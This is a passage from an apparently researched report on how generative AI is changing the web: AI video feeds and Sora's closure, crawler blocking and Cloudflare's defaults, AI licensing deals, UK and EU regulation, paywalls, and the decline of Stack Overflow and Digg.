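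The rule had not removed these channels from the top of the charts by October 2025, when Kapwing collected its channel data, three months after YouTube's announcement. Payment was still attracting producers the following summer. During the 2026 World Cup, fact-checkers in seven countries found unlabelled, sexualised AI images of female football fans going viral. EU DisinfoLab reports that the European Digital Media Observatory named platforms' payment schemes as the main driver.

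Those images also show the limits of labels that depend on the person posting, since someone who earns money because viewers think a picture is real has a strong incentive to leave the label off. LinkedIn has added a menu option for reporting AI content, and kaztaira writes that more than a million people have used it. That figure shows that many people are annoyed, but not how many of the reported posts LinkedIn removed or how often the reports were right.

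Advertisers can exclude content farms before bidding, without waiting for platforms to act, because NewsGuard's list works inside the software they use to buy advertising. But 300 or more new sites appear each month, so such a list is always somewhat out of date, and it protects only the advertisers who pay for it. An advertiser that excludes a farm also reduces competition for the farm's ad space, which may attract a less careful advertiser at a lower price.

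### Feeds made only of AI video

In autumn 2025 Meta and OpenAI each tried to build a social feed of AI-generated videos. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's format could work when "nearly everyone involved is a bot". OpenAI's Sora app let people generate short videos from written prompts and share them. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI was trying to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to TikTok and YouTube.

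Sora reached the top of the American App Store soon after its launch. Its downloads then fell 32% from November to December, usually a good month for apps, according to estimates in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

People were still making many videos on Sora at the end. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, recorded its public feed for 54 days between February and April and counted 3.3 million videos, or about 61,000 a day. Evidently, a feed can keep receiving many new videos while its audience shrinks.

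Cost may have been part of the trouble. Coignion and colleagues estimate that producing about 7.2 billion AI videos in 2026 requires 72,600 specialised chips, including those used for training. If each chip cost $2 an hour, each video would cost about 18 cents. A company that generates every video in its feed pays this even for videos that nobody watches. On YouTube, uploaders pay to make their own videos, and the company has to share advertising revenue only with those who find an audience.

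Sora's failure is therefore weak evidence about AI video elsewhere. The services that Coignion and colleagues could count produce at least 6.2 billion videos a year, and Sora's public feed accounted for well under 1% of that. Viewers who didn't want a feed containing only AI videos may still watch them mixed in with others. In Kapwing's sample of Shorts, a fifth were AI videos.

### Whether machine-made means worse

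A detector estimates whether a model wrote a page but doesn't measure whether the page's advice is correct. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) quotes Graphite's view that AI content is often "as good or better" than human writing. Graphite's business is helping companies attract visitors, but its view has some support from the earlier experiments, in which players valued AI-designed games more highly and non-expert readers tended to prefer AI prose. He and Govindan also cite research in which users of a question-and-answer site reacted to machine-written answers much as they did to human ones.

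Many machine-made pages don't replace the work of a careful writer. He and Govindan found plumbers, heating engineers and clinics using AI to fill their websites. A plumber's AI-written list of services may replace a clumsy list or none, and customers are probably better off. They also found a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with a stray scrap of computer code, a sign that nobody had looked at them before publication. A survey of the web would count both the plumber's list and the car guides as machine-made, but only the guides clearly fit the fear of a low-quality web.

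The evidence from search suggests that fear has not come true. In 2025, human-written articles still held nearly all the first places in Google's results, and many bad pages do not amount to a low-quality equilibrium if people rarely see them. The case for such an equilibrium is stronger in video feeds, where AI videos already reach a large audience and views can earn money regardless of how much care went into the video. Even there, nobody has shown that AI videos displaced better ones.

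Google's results could get worse as model output becomes harder to detect, and in Zhang and Zhang's model, even good machine-made pages add to the clutter. The more immediate problem for careful publishers is losing visits to AI Overviews, even when they rank first. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an AI Overview at the top of the page roughly halved visits to the first-ranked site, which could leave the publisher of the best page with too few visits to pay for the next one.

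## Records of sites and communities closing themselves off

A publisher that can no longer support itself on search traffic can block AI companies' crawlers, charge those companies, charge its readers, or admit only members. A site that blocks every crawler but lets anyone read is still open to people, though all four responses are often described as the web closing. Good records of blocking show a large change since 2023. Records of people losing access are much sparser, and some of the change they show began long before ChatGPT.

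### Who blocks crawlers

A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, individually by name if needed, what to leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited these files for sites whose text went into three large public collections used to train models. The audit covered the roughly 3,950 sites that had contributed the most text, plus 10,000 others chosen at random. Copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine showed how each site's file had changed between 2016 and April 2024.

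In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the collections came from sites that completely barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the audit. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5–7%. Among the sites that contributed the most text, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

AI was clearly the main reason more sites began barring crawlers. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced names for their AI crawlers, and sites mostly continued to allow ordinary search crawlers. In one collection, the large sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Google's search crawler held 1%. But attitudes probably changed more gradually than the rise suggests, because sites could not bar OpenAI's crawler by name until OpenAI published the name. The totals also count a site as restricted even if it barred only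 OpenAI.

Growth later slowed, according to earlier research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in August and September 2025. The rate was above 14% for news and entertainment but 4% for shopping. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found a wider gap among the largest sites, with blocking rates just below 60% for news and below 10% for retailers. Retailers want chatbots to have information about their products, whereas newspapers sell the text that crawlers collect.

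AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), the most recent count, puts GPTBot's blocking rate at 16.8% among the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. AnswerIndex first published 25.2%, then corrected it four days later because that figure had counted 715 sites that refused to provide their robots.txt file. Under the standard for these files, a crawler may treat such a refusal as if the site had set no rules, so AnswerIndex now leaves those sites out. That makes sense for counting stated policies, but a site that refuses requests from unfamiliar software may be more closed than one that only asks crawlers to stay away.

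*Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026 by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, gives a much higher figure. The share depends heavily on whether a study counts sites that block one AI crawler, most of them or all of them.

Most site owners who block AI crawlers object to training but still want their sites to be found. AnswerIndex found that 14.3% to 17.8% of sites blocked each training crawler, but no more than 9.8% blocked any crawler that fetches pages for AI search or for a user's question. Policies also change slowly. Of the 6,317 sites AnswerIndex could compare over six days, 27 changed their rules for any AI crawler.

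A few large publishers go further and admit only crawlers on an approved list. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, adopted this policy in May 2026 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The *Journal*'s list has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which pays for access. Reuters and *Time* had made similar changes by June (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). So far, only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites bar unlisted crawlers.

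Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, so some sites also block them at the server. Deck notes that Perplexity has used disguised crawlers to get around such files, while People Inc.'s servers now block more than 30,000 bots, up from 2,000. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found signs that about a quarter of reputable news sites actively blocked Anthropic's crawler, regardless of their robots.txt rules.

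### How Cloudflare's defaults changed

Some sites block crawlers because their service provider does it for them. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was the first internet infrastructure company to block AI crawlers by default. So many sites use its network that a change in its settings can raise the blocking rate even if few site owners make a decision themselves.

A year later Cloudflare announced a stricter default, to begin on 15 September 2026. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that new sites would block training crawlers and AI agents on any page with advertisements, because an advertisement signals that the owner wants a person to see the page. Search crawlers would still be allowed. The policy also covered existing users of the company's free service, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With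 Default Block on AI Web Crawlers* (2026).

Under the boldest part of Cloudflare's plan, a site that blocked AI training would also have blocked crawlers used for several purposes, including Google's main crawler, and so might have disappeared from Google. Cloudflare softened this on 21 August. Under the revision, a site can state that it doesn't want its pages used for training, and mixed-purpose crawlers that cooperate can keep indexing it for search, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. By September, Google and Apple were honouring such requests, and Microsoft's support through robots.txt was pending (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*).

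In late October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all said they would support a common signal for refusing AI training. The signal is voluntary, and each company has its own timetable (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) argues that much of the coverage left out the longer dispute over internet standards and competition.

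For a site funded by advertising, the bigger limitation is that refusing training doesn't stop AI search answers from taking its visitors. Google's main crawler still collects pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as for ordinary search, so the car-repair site could refuse training everywhere and still lose the reader who wants to know why a wheel wobbles.

### What AI companies pay

Cloudflare introduced "pay per crawl" in July 2025 to let sites charge AI companies each time their software copied a page. In July 2026 it began moving to payment by use, because a company can crawl an item once and use it a thousand times (TechCentral.ie, 2026). If the wheel-balancing guide were crawled once for a cent, it would earn nothing more however many people read answers based on it. At a tenth of a cent per answer, it would earn a dollar from a thousand answers.

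Payment by use is harder to check. A site can see crawler visits in its own records, but the AI company generates answers on its own computers, so the site has to trust the company's or an auditor's count of how often its content is used. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East names Ceramic.ai and You.com as the first partners, and both have far smaller audiences than Google or ChatGPT.

Nearly all the known money comes from private deals with large organisations, and press reports have given figures for a few of these deals. The last column uses the same rate as earlier examples, one cent of advertising revenue per visit.

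| Seller and buyer | Reported payment | Visits that would earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | Over $250 million in five years | 5 billion a year |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | 6 billion a year |
| *New York Times* and Amazon (2025) | $20–25 million a year | 2–2.5 billion a year |

These sums are large compared with what a small site earns, but not compared with the sellers' other income. Amazon's payment is at most about 1% of the *New York Times* company's 2024 revenue. News Corp receives roughly $50 million a year from its deal, and its annual revenue is more than $8 billion.

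The sellers have strong legal departments and material that AI companies would struggle to replace. Deck quotes Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, telling CNBC that the company would try to persuade AI companies to pay, "or we'll sue you". The owner of the car-repair site can't make that threat. The owner's best hope is a regulator or a marketplace that pays small sites automatically.

### What regulators have required

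Britain has gone furthest in giving sites a right to refuse, but it has not required Google to pay them. In its *Publisher CR final decision*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses "publisher" to mean anyone who makes content available on the web, so its June 2026 requirement protects a car-repair site as well as newspapers. Google must also attribute publishers' content properly in its AI features. The CMA expects the right to refuse to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google.

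The requirement will take time to have full effect. Google said it needed nine months, which runs to March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* also describes limits on removing material that Google's models have already been trained on.

On payment, the CMA said in January, in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to do more about "fair and reasonable terms". Since it imposed the requirement only in June, a decision looks unlikely before the middle of 2027. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' pages for AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. Opening the investigation changes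 nothing for publishers, though the Commission can impose remedies at the end of it.

### How many readers pay

A paywall closes a site to people, so subscriber numbers are better evidence of fragmentation than counts of blocked crawlers. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), an annual survey by researchers at Oxford, found that 18% of people in 20 mostly wealthy countries had paid for online news in the past year. The share ranged from 42% in Norway to 10% in Britain, and the average had barely changed for three years.

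If AI answers were leading many readers to subscribe, that average should have risen. It may have risen since, because Google expanded AI Overviews to many more countries during 2025. But publishers can put up paywalls without more people paying. The average then stays flat and some readers lose access, which is worse for public access than if more people had subscribed.

The gap between Norway and Britain also weakens the case that technology is the deciding factor. People in both countries could use ChatGPT, but Norway has a long tradition of newspaper subscriptions and strong local papers, while British readers can read the BBC's news website without a subscription.

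People's willingness to pay for news is weak evidence that they would pay for the rest of the web. A person may subscribe to one newspaper and never consider paying for a page about tyres. Cloudflare's new charging tool may eventually make small payments easier, since it can charge human visitors as well as machines, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Readers would still find it hard to judge whether a page is worth the money before reading it.

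### Groups, newsletters and checks on identity

People were moving into private groups well before generative AI. WhatsApp grew from one billion monthly users in 2016 to two billion in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and took about five more years to reach three billion in 2025. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that private messaging and small groups were already the fastest-growing parts of online communication.

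These totals don't measure how much conversation has left the open web. Most WhatsApp groups probably replace text messages, phone calls and emails, which were never public. Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, is more relevant because many hobby groups and software projects use it for discussions that might once have taken place on a public forum. Search engines can't find most of those discussions. But Discord's user count combines groups that left a public forum with friends who play games together.

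Newsletters have grown quickly. Substack said it had five million paid subscriptions in March 2025, up from three million about a year earlier. That year included an American presidential election, which may have increased demand, and one reader can hold several subscriptions. Some of Substack's growth has also added to the open web, since many of its writers publish free posts that anyone can open, and the earlier traffic figures showed the site gaining visits from search.

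Sites have also begun to check who their visitors are, and the law is a major reason. Since July 2025, Britain has required services that allow pornography and some other harmful material to check users' ages. Australia has barred people under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025. Both laws are meant to protect children and would exist without chatbots. But age checks make a site harder to enter anonymously, and the site can also use them to keep out some bots.

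Such checks create risks for the people who pass them. In October 2025 Discord said that attackers had gained access to images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside company that handled customer support, including appeals over age checks. Lee and Becker concede that systems that let traffic through because a trusted company vouches for it may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

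Websites will have a stronger economic reason to verify visitors if advertisers refuse to pay for pages that AI agents open. So far, checks required by law are much better documented than checks that websites have added to protect their advertising.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, provides the clearest evidence that AI can reduce activity in an open community. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on the site with activity on Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, since early versions of ChatGPT were poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other forums.

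The decline continued long after the study ended. Programmers posted roughly 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT appeared and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. AI can't explain all of the decline, since monthly questions had already halved from their peak of about 200,000 in the mid-2010s. That earlier drop happened partly because common questions had been answered and partly because many newcomers resented how readily the site's volunteers closed their posts.

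The company licensed its archive to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May, without publishing the price. Some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, and the site suspended several of them. Licensing brings the owner income from existing answers but doesn't give anyone a reason to write more.

Anyone can still read Stack Overflow's old answers for free, but programmers have taken their new questions to AI assistants, in conversations that nobody else can see. If an assistant solves an unusual bug for one programmer, the next programmer to encounter it will find no public record of the solution. Counting paywalls or private groups would not capture this loss.

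### Reddit

Reddit remains open to readers but charges for automated access or blocks it. In April 2023 it announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, which outside software uses to read posts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit shouldn't give such valuable material to the world's largest companies for free. The price also forced several popular independent apps to close. That June, thousands of Reddit communities went private for a time in protest, so people lost access to them because of a dispute that began partly over AI.

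In 2024, Reddit signed licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI. It then changed its robots.txt file to bar crawlers without an agreement. For a while, readers could find new Reddit posts through Google, which paid Reddit, but not through Bing.

Reddit also sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' comments to train its Claude models, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in a July 2025 statement supporting Cloudflare's default block that AI companies, search engines and researchers should all have to identify themselves when they crawl a site.

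These measures bring in much less than advertising does. In the second quarter of 2025, Reddit earned $465 million from advertising and $35 million from everything else, mostly data licensing. Its advertising revenue has since reached $847 million a quarter. At that rate, the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays is less than 2% of what advertisers pay. Reddit therefore has a strong reason to stay open to people. Its success shows that advertising can still support an open community, though few other sites have as many users to show advertisements to.

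### Digg

Digg was a popular site in the 2000s where users voted for links they liked. In March 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder, Alexis Ohanian, announced that they would revive it with a focus on "humanity and connection" (Ortutay, 2025, *Fresh off his bid to aquire TikTok, Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian*). They planned to use AI to help moderate discussions (Lee, 2025, *A Digg-Reddit Slugfest Has Web 2.0 Vibes*).

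The relaunched Digg opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later, with heavy job cuts (TechSpot (2026)). Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots. In a memo quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), he wrote that spammers had noticed at once that links from Digg still helped pages rank on Google. According to Chowdhry's *Digg* (2026), the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside suppliers, but could not keep up. Fake votes were especially damaging because the site used votes to decide what everyone saw.

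Mezzell also blamed the "gravitational pull" of larger rivals, in remarks reported by the Daily Dot. This is hard to separate from the problem of bots, because small sites are easier to manipulate. A thousand fake votes can take over a site where real users cast 2,000 a day, but would hardly matter on one where they cast a million. The manipulation also made it harder for Digg to grow. Only the company has described what happened in detail, and it may find it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest in the site.

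The spammers on Digg also had an old motive, which was to get links that Google would count. Donath and Schneier described people building fake links for Google long before language models, and AI has made the accounts that post them cheaper and more convincing. If Google had stopped giving weight to links from Digg, many of the spammers would have had no reason to post there.

Digg has since returned in a different form. Perez's *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed* describes a service that follows influential people and picks out the news they are discussing, with Rose working on it full-time. With this design, Digg doesn't have to verify that thousands of unknown voters are real, but ordinary users have less influence over what appears.

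Reddit built its audience before it became cheap to run convincing fake accounts. Anyone starting an open forum now has to deal with them from the first day, when there are too few real members to outvote them. Invitations or identity checks would help but would also slow the growth a new forum needs.

### What closure costs, and what it protects

The Internet Archive has lost access to many news sites because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. More than 340 American local news outlets were limiting its access by June 2026, according to a Nieman Lab count reported in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The *New York Times* and the *Guardian* have also restricted it, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that some European media have too.

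If a local paper blocks the Wayback Machine and later closes and takes its website down, there may be no public copy of its reporting. Historians would lose it, as would residents who wanted to know what the council had promised ten years earlier. Longpre and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to trace how websites had changed their rules, so future researchers may find it harder to measure the closing of the web. Mark Graham, who runs the archive, objected to the blocks in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). Nieman Lab quoted J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, who thought that the blocking "absolutely sucks" but was also rational.

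Rules aimed at AI companies can also restrict other useful software. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt, points out that journalists, security researchers and price-comparison services also depend on automated access. She accepts that AI crawlers can slow sites down or knock them offline. A publisher could solve that problem by limiting how often crawlers visit instead of blocking them. In Cloudflare's data, more than half of AI crawler traffic fetches pages that haven't changed, so much of it could probably be cut.

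Blocking may also make AI answers worse. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that robots.txt rules against AI crawlers were less common on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites. If a developer respects those rules, misinformation therefore makes up a larger share of the material available to train its models. The effect on any one answer could be small, because developers filter what they collect and license some of what they can't copy. Sam Michelson, whose consultancy studied the visibility of 44 news sites in eight AI services, warns in Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* that a publisher's absence can affect which sources these services use instead.

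A paywall shuts out readers who can't afford to subscribe, while an AI company with a licence may still be able to use the article. Those readers might get the main facts from a free AI assistant, perhaps with an advertisement below the answer, but they would miss the rest of the reporting.

Some people benefit when sites and communities close themselves off. Subscriptions let a reporter spend a month on a story that advertising revenue from visits would never have covered. Members of a private group can discuss an illness without strangers, advertisers or crawlers reading what they write, and their moderators have fewer fake accounts to remove. Dow Jones's approved list strengthens its negotiating position without affecting its human readers.

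Many groups could keep these benefits and still share some of what they know with the public. A private forum of mechanics could publish a monthly page on the faults its members had solved, leaving out their names and arguments. But somebody would have to write that page, and advertising would hardly pay for the time if most people read an AI answer instead of visiting it.
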